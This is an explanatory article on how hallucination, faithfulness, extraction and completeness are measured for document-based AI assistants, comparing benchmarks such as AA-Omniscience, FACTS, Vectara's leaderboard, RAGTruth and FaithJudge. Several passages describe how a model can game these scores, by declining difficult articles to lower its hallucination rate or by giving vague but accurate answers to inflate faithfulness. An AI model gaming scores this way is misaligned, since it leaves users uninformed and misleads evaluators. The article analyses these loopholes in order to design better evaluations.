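The table compares four other models from autumn 2026. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the current results page, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The figures marked "about" are calculated from that score or from the other columns.

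| Model and effort | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gives the fewest wrong answers, but also the fewest right ones. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than those in the table, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current results page, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

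The rate also does not measure how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81%. Haiku was correct on 16% of questions and GPT-5 on 39%, so Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Excluding partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, so an answer from either model was about equally likely to be wrong.

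News reports sometimes omit the denominator of a hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the model as hallucinating "4.2% of the time", but the rate is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Voss adds that the model answers at least 45% of questions correctly. If so, it failed on at most 55%, and 4.2% of those is at most 2.3% of all questions.

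Even with the right denominator, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not measure how often it would make errors in answers from documents, such as misreading 180 as 200 or dropping the approval rule. AA-Omniscience asks hard questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, and it gives the model nothing to read. An employee's question about the Geneva limit is the opposite case, because no model could know the answer from training but the context contains it.

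The nearest equivalent for documents is the fabrication rate, which also measures how often a system answers when it should decline. But a fabrication test gives every system the same unanswerable questions, whereas in AA-Omniscience each model's rate is calculated over only the questions it failed to answer correctly. The tests also require different skills, and a model might have one without the other, because declining in AA-Omniscience requires judging how well it remembers something, while declining the question about Zurich requires noticing that the handbook has no limit for Zurich.

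### Grounding and recall on the FACTS Leaderboard

The FACTS Leaderboard gives evidence that faithfulness and factual recall are separate abilities. Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on four tests. FACTS Parametric tests factual recall. FACTS Grounding uses human-written requests for long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, with an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models check each answer against the prompt alone, and an answer fails if any claim that needs support lacks it or if the answer does not properly address the request. In FACTS Search, the model has to find the answer with a web search tool, and FACTS Multimodal has questions about images.

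Each cell below gives the score in per cent, with the rank among the 15 models in brackets:

| Model | Grounding | Recall | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 46.9 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 41.0 (6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 46.1 (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 39.2 (9) |
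| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 25.7 (14) |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 39.9 (8) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro score almost the same on grounding, but Gemini 3 Pro scores 46 points higher on recall. OpenAI's o3 ranks fourth on recall but second to last on grounding, possibly because it adds facts from memory to its answers or often fails to address the request. The published scores do not show which.

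Recall can also improve while grounding gets worse. From Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose by 13 points on FACTS Parametric and 18 on SimpleQA Verified, but the grounding score fell by 5 points.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For each model, d is the difference between its two ranks, and n is the number of models:

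ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 402) / (15 × 224) ≈ 0.28

So a model's rank on recall is a poor guide to its rank on grounding. The correlation rises only from 0.28 to 0.34 when models are ranked by accuracy on the questions they attempted, which addresses the concern that penalising cautious models for declining to answer could distort the comparison. It remains 0.28 when the ranking excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which came second and third but also served as the grounding judges. Models tend to favour their own output, and a judge may also favour other models from the same company, which this exclusion doesn't address.

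Fifteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, and it assumes the models are independent, although they came from only four companies. Newer models have since replaced all fifteen, and the correlation may differ among current models. The large gaps for individual models are firmer evidence, because the margins of error on the grounding and recall scores are only two or three points.

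FACTS Search differs from document-grounded question answering, though it might look closer to it than recall does because the model reads text it has retrieved. The judge compares the answer with a known correct answer and does not check whether the retrieved pages support it. The model also has to write good search queries and often has to combine several facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on grounding and thirteenth on search. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last on search partly because Cheng and colleagues removed every question that it could answer without searching.

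The leaderboard ranks models by the average of the four scores, which puts o3 (52.0) just above Claude 4.5 Opus (51.3). A company choosing between the two for its travel assistant would do better to compare their grounding scores, where Claude leads by 26 points.

### When the prompt conflicts with what the model learned

If a document and the model's memory agree, a right answer could have come from either. Researchers make them disagree to find out which one the model relies on. For example, if most employers give staff 30 days to file a claim, an evaluator can change the deadline in an employee handbook to 17 days and ask the model what the deadline is. An answer of "17 days" shows that the model used the handbook, while "30 days" suggests parametric leakage, meaning that the model answered from memory.

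Jeripity Venkata's experiment placed a sentence with a wrong answer before each question, so every answer that agreed with the sentence was both faithful and false. The score on such a test therefore measures both how well a model keeps to its documents and how readily it repeats their mistakes.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a less direct conflict, where the prompt does not state the answer but includes a detail that rules out the tempting one. In one set of 2,925 questions, they described two similar scientists in terms that fitted both, then added a fact that excluded one. For example, a prompt might describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The mention of relativity suggests Einstein, but the word "not"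 excludes him.

Hu and colleagues tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models and found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% in one setting. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so they had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

A second set of 500 questions covers everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, even though people would usually walk such a short distance. DeepSeek got 36.4% of these questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

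Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model. Write yₛ for the tempting answer, y* for the right one and z for the prompt. Let πₛ and π* stand for how common the association behind each answer was in the training text. Then, approximately:

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ (πₛ / π*) × (qₛ / q*)

qₛ is the probability of the tempting answer once the model has followed the tempting association, and q* is the same for the right answer and the right association. Hu and colleagues assume that qₛ is at least as large as q*. If the tempting association was also more common in training, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the model prefers the wrong answer.

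The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt's wording does not change the model's preference between the two associations. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not apply to a model that can use the prompt to tell the associations apart. Making that distinction is much of what reading a document involves. The formula therefore describes what happens when a model fails to use the prompt, but not how often it fails. The experiments suggest that most models use the prompt most of the time.

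Hu and colleagues did not give their models documents, so the error rates do not carry over to the travel assistant. The contrast with Jeripity Venkata's results is still suggestive. Models nearly always repeated an answer the prompt gave outright, but failed more often when they had to apply a detail that went against a familiar pattern. If the same holds for handbooks, an assistant will seldom misstate the 180-franc limit. It is more likely to miss that 1,080 francs is over the approval threshold, especially if it has learned that routine hotel claims need no approval. An evaluator who alters documents should therefore change some rules the model has to apply, as well as figures it only has to repeat.

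### Whether repeating a document's error is a hallucination

Suppose someone asks the assistant for the capital of Switzerland, and it answers "Geneva" because that is the capital given in the handbook. This answer is a hallucination under the definitions from Merriam-Webster and OpenAI, but not under the one from Ji and colleagues.

The argument for calling it a hallucination when a system repeats a document's error is that the user ends up with a false belief, whatever its origin. The capital of Switzerland hardly matters to a travel claim, but the handbook could also wrongly place Switzerland in the European Union and tell staff that they can therefore skip customs declarations. An employee who relied on the assistant could then break the law. If the system had the correct information but didn't mention it, it served that employee badly, yet it would still get full marks for faithfulness.

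On the other hand, the assistant followed its instructions. The error is in the handbook, and changing the model won't correct it. Counting the answer as a hallucination would also reward models for replacing the document's content with what they learned in training, which is dangerous when the document is right and the training data is out of date or reflects another employer's rules. Some users also want the document's version even if it is wrong. For example, an auditor checking the handbook for mistakes needs an assistant that reports exactly what it says.

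FACTS Grounding and FACTS Multimodal differ in whether they test answers against facts outside the prompt. In FACTS Grounding, the judges check an answer only against the prompt, so an answer that repeats a document's error passes. In FACTS Multimodal, an answer fails if it contradicts the image, the reference facts or common knowledge.

A third option is for the assistant to report what the document contains and point out the error. This is often the most useful answer, but the formulas treat it oddly:

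| Answer | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Geneva is the capital." | Yes | No |
| "Bern is the capital." | No | Yes |
| "The handbook names Geneva as the capital, but the capital is Bern." | First half only | Yes |

The first half of the third answer is both true and faithful because it attributes the claim to the handbook. The second half contradicts the context, so the whole answer fails under the strict faithfulness formula. An evaluator who wants assistants to point out errors needs an exception for corrections that the answer clearly separates from the document's content. The milder wording "The handbook names Geneva as the capital, which may be a mistake" avoids most of the problem because it expresses doubt without replacing the document's claim with a fact from memory.

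A model's warnings about errors in a document can also be wrong. If a handbook gives a new tax rate and the model learned the old one, it may flag the correct figure as an error, and staff who see many such warnings will start to ignore them. To measure this, an evaluator could plant errors in some copies of a document, leave others intact, and count how many planted errors and how many correct statements the model flags.

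In document-grounded question answering, it is better to count an error repeated from the documents as faithful and record it separately as a failure of factual correctness. The faithfulness score then shows whether the model kept to its documents, and the correctness score shows whether the documents need fixing. Checking correctness is worth the effort mainly for documents that describe the outside world, and for errors that affect the answer. An error about the Swiss capital, for example, does not affect the answer for the employee who asked about six nights in Geneva.

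## Summarisation: what a score on summaries says about answers to questions

Summarisation became the usual test of faithfulness because it takes little preparation. Any article can serve as the context and the instruction stays the same, so nobody has to write questions or check that the documents answer them. The model also receives the complete source, so a retriever can't cause the errors. Researchers were already studying whether summaries agree with their sources before ChatGPT appeared, so later evaluators had labelled examples and automatic detectors to start from.

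People often use the resulting scores to choose a model for answering questions. That makes sense only if the models that summarise faithfully also answer faithfully.

### How Vectara's leaderboard works

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. It launched its leaderboard in 2023 and replaced the test in late 2025. The current version works like this:

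1. The model receives one article and a prompt asking for a concise, factual summary based only on that article. The prompt rules out inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence.
2. A detector called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.
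3. Vectara repeats this for every article and calculates two rates.

With N articles, s summaries written and h summaries below the threshold, the rates are:

hallucination rate = h / s

answer rate = s / N

Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles. A model that would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles if it answered them all has a rate of 10%. If it declines 50 of those 100, it produces 50 summaries with hallucinations out of 950, a rate of 5.3%. Its answer rate is then 95%, just enough to appear in Vectara's main chart. Comparing models therefore requires both rates.

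Each summary passes or fails at a threshold of 0.5, so a score of 0.49 counts the same as a score of 0.02. The published rate does not separate contradictions from unsupported additions. It also does not measure completeness, so a summary of the travel handbook that leaves out the approval rule could pass.

Vectara's announcement of the new version ends by offering readers HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations. The company therefore has a commercial interest in hallucination looking like a serious problem and in its own detector being the standard measure. It also keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test but prevents outsiders from checking individual verdicts.

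### From short news articles to long technical ones

The original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 documents from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, report that the median length was 217 words and that a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer. By August 2025 the leading models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3%. On 1,000 documents, that means between 6 and 13 summaries with hallucinations, so chance could easily change the order at the top.

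The detector, HHEM, also had a problem. Tamber and colleagues compared the old leaderboard's ranking of ten models with one based on human labels from FaithBench, and the two rankings disagreed on 16 of the 45 pairs. FaithBench's articles are unusually hard for detectors, so HHEM probably did better on ordinary ones.

The new version has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex. One example, from a technical manual, explains how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its boot order.

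Rates rose sharply in the results that Vectara published at the launch in late 2025. The lowest was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model. Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Chance affects the ranking much less with gaps this wide and almost eight times as many articles.

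The cause of the rise in rates is harder to identify, because Vectara changed the articles, the prompt and the detector version at the same time. Vectara's breakdown shows higher rates for complex articles and for long ones, but the 20% limit also allows longer summaries for longer articles, with 400 words for a 2,000-word article and only 40 for a 200-word one. A longer summary, like a longer answer, makes more claims, so it is more likely to contain an error even when the error rate per claim is the same.

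Some models that did badly on these summaries, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, have done well on other requests about documents. Both were near the top on FACTS Grounding, which has documents of similar length. This is only weak evidence that the task affects how well a model does, because the two tests use different judges and compare different sets of models.

### The argument from summaries to answers

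In a system with retrieval, the model condenses the retrieved text into an answer. When Vectara introduced the original leaderboard, it therefore argued in *Cut the Bull: Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that accuracy at summarising gives an estimate of "how accurate these systems are when provided with accurate search results".

The condition about search results excludes many failures. In the system that Leung and colleagues studied, about two thirds of the errors began before the generator received anything. Even when the context contains the right passages, the argument assumes that summarising and answering take the same skill, that they give the model the same chances to go wrong, and that the model adds facts from its training equally often in both.

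Summarising a document and answering questions about it take overlapping skills. A poster by Tamber and colleagues includes Grok 3's summary of a news report about an explosion at a chemical plant. The report described the plant's product as "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary called it carcinogenic. The report mentioned "no reports" of casualties from an earlier explosion, but the summary said there were no casualties. A model that drops such qualifications in a summary may well shorten "up to 180 francs" to "180 francs" in an answer.

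But answering a question often takes more than restating the document. *LIT-RAGBench*, a test of the generator in systems with retrieval, has separate categories for integrating evidence, multi-step reasoning, logic, reading tables and abstaining. A good summary of the travel handbook would repeat the nightly limit, the deadline and the approval threshold. To answer the employee, the model must also work out the total and the date, and notice that the approval rule applies. Vectara deliberately leaves these steps out of its leaderboard by ruling out inference in the prompt.

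Summarisation also gives a model different chances to go wrong. A model writing a summary chooses what to include, so it can leave out a confusing passage or copy it word for word. A model answering a question has to use that passage if it contains the answer. The question can also contain a mistake. An employee might ask, "Which form do I need for the business-class flights the handbook allows?", although the handbook does not mention flights. Summarising the handbook doesn't test how a model handles a false assumption like this, or a question with no answer, such as the one about the limit in Zurich.

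In other ways, summarising is harder, because a summary has to cover the main points of the whole text, while an answer may need only one of them. If someone had asked how many people the chemical plant explosion hurt, Grok 3 could have replied "six" without mentioning any of the details it got wrong. A model's hallucination rate on summaries may therefore overstate how often it would go wrong on simple questions and understate how often it would go wrong on difficult ones.

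### RAGTruth: six older models on three tasks

The best way to test the argument is to give the same models different tasks. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) did this with six models from 2023. The models answered everyday questions, each supplied with three retrieved passages, and summarised news articles. They also did a data-to-text writing task, in which they wrote an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from structured data, such as whether it has parking, and up to three customer reviews.

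This produced 17,790 responses. Two people marked the hallucinated words in each, and a third reviewed the response if they differed considerably. They sorted the errors into four types:

- *Evident conflict*: the response directly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number or name.
- *Subtle conflict*: the response changes the meaning, often by replacing a term with one that has different implications.
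- *Evident baseless information*: the response adds details for which the source has no evidence.
- *Subtle baseless information*: the response adds inferences, opinions or common assumptions that a reader can't verify from the source.

The two kinds of conflict correspond to contradiction, and the two kinds of baseless information to unsupported addition. In one example, a passage recommended 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. They also marked unsupported additions as hallucinations when the additions were true, but tagged these so that other researchers could exclude them.

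The types of error differ by task. In RAGTruth responses, baseless information makes up 93% of the characters marked as hallucinated in answers and 66% in summaries, according to *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026). We would expect this if answering questions draws more on what a model already knows than summarising does. For example, a model asked how to prepare for an ultrasound can add general medical advice, which it has seen often in training.

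However, the labels don't show where an addition came from, and some additions may be entirely made up. Everyday questions are also an extreme case, because models know so much about the subjects. A company's travel rules are less familiar, but they resemble rules the model has seen elsewhere. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes earlier research in which models often accepted convincing outside evidence, but could favour their own knowledge when the evidence partly agreed with it. A model might do the same with a handbook that has mostly standard rules and one unusual deadline, especially if the employee asks about the deadline.

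The difference in error types also affects automatic scoring. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection* found 87.6% of the evident baseless information in answers but only 50.1% in summaries. So a detector that works well on one task may undercount errors on the other.

The table gives the percentage of responses in which Niu and colleagues' annotators marked at least one hallucination, calculated from the published counts:

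| Model | Answers | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 | 22 | 84 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 65 | 93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 31 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 46 | 86 |
| All six | 29 | 30 | 69 |

The overall hallucination rates for answers and summaries are almost the same only because opposite differences between models cancel out in the average. Mistral 7B hallucinated in 65% of its summaries and 38% of its answers, while four of the other five models did worse on answers. The rates for data-to-text are high partly because some models reported that a business lacked a feature when the field was empty, which the annotators counted as baseless.

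The models rank similarly on answers and summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.77, mainly because the two OpenAI models are far ahead of the rest on both. Of the two smallest models, Llama 2 7B did better than Mistral 7B on summaries, but its hallucination rate on answers was 13 points higher. Both models had 0.59 hallucinated passages per hundred words of answer, so Llama's higher rate is largely due to its longer answers.

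Hallucinations increased with source length in summaries but not in answers. Niu and colleagues divided the sources for each task into three groups by length. Summaries averaged 0.29 hallucinated passages in the shortest group and 0.44 in the longest, while answers averaged about 0.5 in all three. But the sources for questions had at most about 400 words, while the articles for summaries ran to more than 1,400, so answers might also get worse with longer sources. If they don't, Vectara's move to longer articles made its test harder in a way that matters less for answering questions.

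### FaithJudge: newer models on the same tasks

Newer models make far fewer errors than these six. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) gives results from July 2025 for 46 models on the three RAGTruth tasks and on summaries of FaithBench articles. FaithJudge, the automatic judge that Tamber and colleagues tried on FaithBench, is guided by human labels for other responses to the same source. Each model in the table wrote 150 RAGTruth summaries, 72 FaithBench summaries, 139 answers and 150 data-to-text overviews. The figures are percentages of responses judged to be hallucinated, and the last row is calculated from the 30 models with the lowest overall rates.

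| Model | Answers | Summaries (RAGTruth) | Summaries (FaithBench) | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 4.7 | 19.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 10.0 | 40.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.7 | 12.7 | 43.1 | 20.0 |
| o3, high effort | 3.6 | 20.7 | 43.1 | 18.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.0 | 21.3 | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.3 | 74.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Average of the leading 30 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 38.7 | 15.7 |

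On the RAGTruth sources, 41 of the 46 models hallucinated less often in answers than in summaries, probably in part because the prompt asked for concise answers. But the choice of articles mattered much more than whether the model was summarising or answering. Among the leading 30 models, the average hallucination rate for summaries was 27 percentage points higher on FaithBench than on RAGTruth, while the average rates for RAGTruth summaries and answers differed by only 5 points. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a 3% rate on somebody else's articles will have the same rate on the company's own questions.

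All of these rates are for harder documents than usual, because Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one of the six original models had made an error. This filter may also have made one task harder than another, so the gap between answers and summaries is less certain than it looks. FaithJudge also counts invalid responses, such as a failure to summarise the article meaningfully, as hallucinations, whereas Vectara's main leaderboard leaves refusals out.

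The filter matters less for ranking the models, because all of them were tested on the same sources. Across all 46 models, the rank correlation between scores on RAGTruth summaries and answers is about 0.69. Much of that correlation comes from very small models, which did badly at everything. Among the top 30 models, it is 0.51.

The lower figure must partly reflect the particular sources and chance, not just the difference between summarising and answering, because the two sets of summaries don't agree much better with each other. Their correlation for the same 30 models is 0.54. GPT-4o's 5.0% on answers is 7 errors out of 139, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 10%. The measured rates of 24 of the leading 30 models fall within that range, so their order on answers is largely uncertain.

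A few differences are too large to attribute to chance. Qwen2.5-72B hallucinated less often than o3 on RAGTruth summaries, but it hallucinated in 18.7% of its answers, compared with 3.6% for o3. Phi-4-mini matched GPT-4o on answers, even though its hallucination rate was twice as high on RAGTruth summaries and almost four times as high on data-to-text. The overall FaithJudge ranking would not show these differences, because only 139 of its 511 test items are questions.

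A company choosing a model for its travel assistant could reasonably use a summarisation leaderboard to rule out the models near the bottom. To choose among the top models, it would do better to write a few hundred questions about its own handbook, including some that need arithmetic and some that rest on a false assumption, and check the models' answers.

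## Extraction and completeness: whether the answer gives what the documents state

Suppose the company asks each model for the nightly hotel limit in Geneva, and one replies, "The handbook sets a limit for Geneva." The reply is faithful but useless. To catch it, an evaluator has to check whether the answer gives the fact that the documents state:

extraction accuracy = k / n

Here n is the number of questions that the documents answer, and k is the number for which the system gives the documented answer. A refusal doesn't count towards k, because the documents contain the answer. The documented answer doesn't have to be true. If a handbook says that the Swiss capital is Geneva, "Geneva" counts towards k and "Bern" doesn't.

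### Exact match, F1 and recall

The evaluator first writes a reference answer to each question, such as "180 francs". The traditional scores compare its words with the words of the system's answer, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact match is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Recall and F1 count words:

recall = s / r

F1 = 2s / (r + m)

r is the number of words in the reference, m the number in the system's answer, and s the number they share. Recall ignores the length of the answer, while F1 falls as the answer gets longer. For the question about Geneva, the scores are:

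| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "180 francs" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "You can claim up to 180 francs per night there." | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| "180 francs, including breakfast" | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "200 francs" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second answer is right and the most helpful of the four, but it fails exact match and has a lower F1 than the wrong figure in the last row. It gets full recall, as it should, but so does the third answer, which adds a made-up breakfast. Even "Nobody can claim 180 francs there" would get full recall.

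*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) measured how often these scores are wrong. Graduate students judged 1,200 answers from four models to questions whose retrieved text included the right passage. They accepted 961 answers. Exact match accepted only 22% of those 961, but it accepted only one of the 239 that the students rejected. Average recall was 0.85 for the answers the students accepted and 0.23 for those they rejected. Of the answers they accepted that had an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were simply more elaborate than the reference.

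The choice of score can reverse a ranking. The table gives results in per cent on Natural Questions, where the reference answers average about two words. FiD is a small model trained specifically on Natural Questions.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
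| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

FiD had learned to write answers as short as the references, while Llama 2 wrote full sentences. FiD therefore led by 46 points on exact match but trailed by 5 on recall. Recall may slightly overstate Llama 2's performance, because a long answer is more likely to include the reference words by accident. Recall still agreed with the students' judgments better than any other word-counting score Adlakha and colleagues tried, with a rank correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match. GPT-4's judgments agreed with the students' even more closely, at 0.67. Many newer tests, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS Search, use a model to decide whether an answer matches the reference.

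### Separate scores for correctness and faithfulness

A better match with the reference doesn't solve the problem of the invented breakfast, because the reference contains nothing about breakfast. Adlakha and colleagues therefore scored each model's correctness with recall and its faithfulness with K-Precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the source passage.

On Natural Questions, Llama 2 had the highest recall but a K-Precision of only 69.4%, while Flan-T5 had a K-Precision of 94.0% but recall 5 points lower than Llama 2's. Adlakha and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness.

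K-Precision is a rough measure, though. "1,000 francs a night" scores 100% against the handbook because every word appears somewhere in it, while "You can claim up to 180 francs per night there" scores 60%. K-Precision's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was 0.50, only slightly below GPT-4's 0.55. Some of Flan-T5's lead may therefore come from copying the passage's wording more closely.

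The practice of scoring correctness and faithfulness separately has lasted better than the word counts, and researchers now also use it in training. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, start from the fact that many systems learn from a reward based on exact match or F1. Such a reward barely penalises additions. In their example, the evidence gives 1889 as the year of the Eiffel Tower's completion. The system answers correctly, then adds the construction time and the number of iron parts, which the evidence doesn't mention. They change the reward to:

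R = α · F1 − λ · H

H is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the risk that the answer contains a hallucination. A small classifier calculates it from the model's internal activity. The weights α and λ set how much each part matters.

They then reported task scores separately from the share of answers with unsupported claims. With one of their three base models, Qwen3-8B, average F1 rose by 1.3 points over the strongest earlier system they tested, and the share of RAGTruth answers with unsupported claims fell by 10.7 points. With the other two, that share fell by 5.6 and 3.3 points. So the trade-off that Adlakha and colleagues saw isn't inevitable. But the classifier learned from pairs of true and false statements about the world and doesn't check the documents. A risk estimate based on the evidence might do better.

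### When every claim is right but the answer misleads

The employee who spent six nights in Geneva asked how much to claim and by when. "Up to 1,080 francs, by 3 April" answers both parts, and the handbook supports both facts, so the answer is fully faithful. An evaluator whose reference contains only those two facts would also give it full marks for extraction. But the answer doesn't mention that the claim needs a manager's approval, so the employee might file without it and have the claim rejected.

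Completeness measures this failure. With R for the set of facts in the documents that the question calls for:

completeness = (facts in R that the answer gives) / (all facts in R)

For this question, R contains the amount, the deadline and the approval rule, so the answer scores 2/3, or 67%. If the employee had stayed five nights, the total would be 900 francs and R would not include the approval rule, so the same answer with the new figure would be complete.

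R can be hard to settle. If an employee asks only "By when must I file?", some evaluators would still want the assistant to mention approval because it takes time to get, while others would call that padding. The evaluator has to decide which facts to require before seeing the answers, or the choice may be influenced by what a favoured system happened to include.

Extraction accuracy and completeness overlap when a question has a single short answer. But when the documents attach conditions, exceptions or deadlines to the fact the user asked for, as company policies often do, an answer can state that fact accurately and still be incomplete.

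### Whether an omission is a hallucination

One reason to count the missing approval rule as a hallucination is that someone who reads "Up to 1,080 francs, by 3 April" will probably assume that nothing else is necessary. The employee would be no worse off if the assistant had contradicted the handbook by writing "You don't need approval". Under Rashkin and colleagues' attribution standard, answers that leave out important context also fail.

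Omissions are also common enough that ignoring them can make a system look much safer than it is. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found inaccuracies in 10%, hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. At least 15% therefore had only omissions, and a check for just inaccuracies and hallucinations would have passed them. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are probably out of date.

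One argument against counting omissions as hallucinations is that "hallucination" ordinarily means something that isn't there, while an omission leaves out something that is. The faithfulness formula also can't detect omissions, because it covers only the claims in the answer. Every answer leaves out most of the documents, so an omission is an error only in relation to what the reader needs. Two judges could agree that the handbook supports an answer and still disagree about whether the answer should have mentioned approval.

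Omissions and inventions also tend to need different fixes. In a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital unit, a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked overnight to draft summaries of patients' stays for 11 doctors, according to the trade publication TechTarget. The medical reference service epocrates reports that missing information was the most common problem (25%), ahead of factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%). Many of the missing items concerned events after the system had written the draft, or laboratory data stored outside the clinical notes. The model never received this information, so a better model couldn't have included it. Other missing items were details that the model failed to identify as important, which a better model or prompt might fix.

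It is better to report omissions in a separate completeness score than to count them in the hallucination rate, because a single figure would not show which problem is larger. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately in machine-written clinical notes, using 12,999 sentences labeled by clinicians. It found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

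The exception is a dropped qualification such as "up to" or "reportedly", which changes a claim the answer makes, so it is a faithfulness error. Leaving out the approval rule changes no other claim and should lower only the completeness score.

### How saying little raises a faithfulness score

If omissions are not penalized, a model can improve its faithfulness score by leaving out anything it might get wrong. Suppose a model gives full answers to 100 requests and 80 of them are faithful. If it replaced the other 20 with vague but accurate remarks, its score would rise from 80% to 100%, but users would be no better informed.

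Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* to prevent this. It has 1,719 requests, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. The documents come from the web, cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks, but their writers avoided anything that required mathematics or complex reasoning, so the employee's question about six nights in Geneva would probably not have qualified.

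Three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers in two steps:

1. Each judge decides whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. If all three agree that it doesn't, the answer is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.
2. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim makes the answer inaccurate.

The score is the percentage of accurate answers, averaged over the judges. Under this rule, the model that replaced 20 bad answers with vague remarks would stay at 80% if the judges agreed on all 20.

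In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The ineligible answer reads, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this answer, but the answer gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

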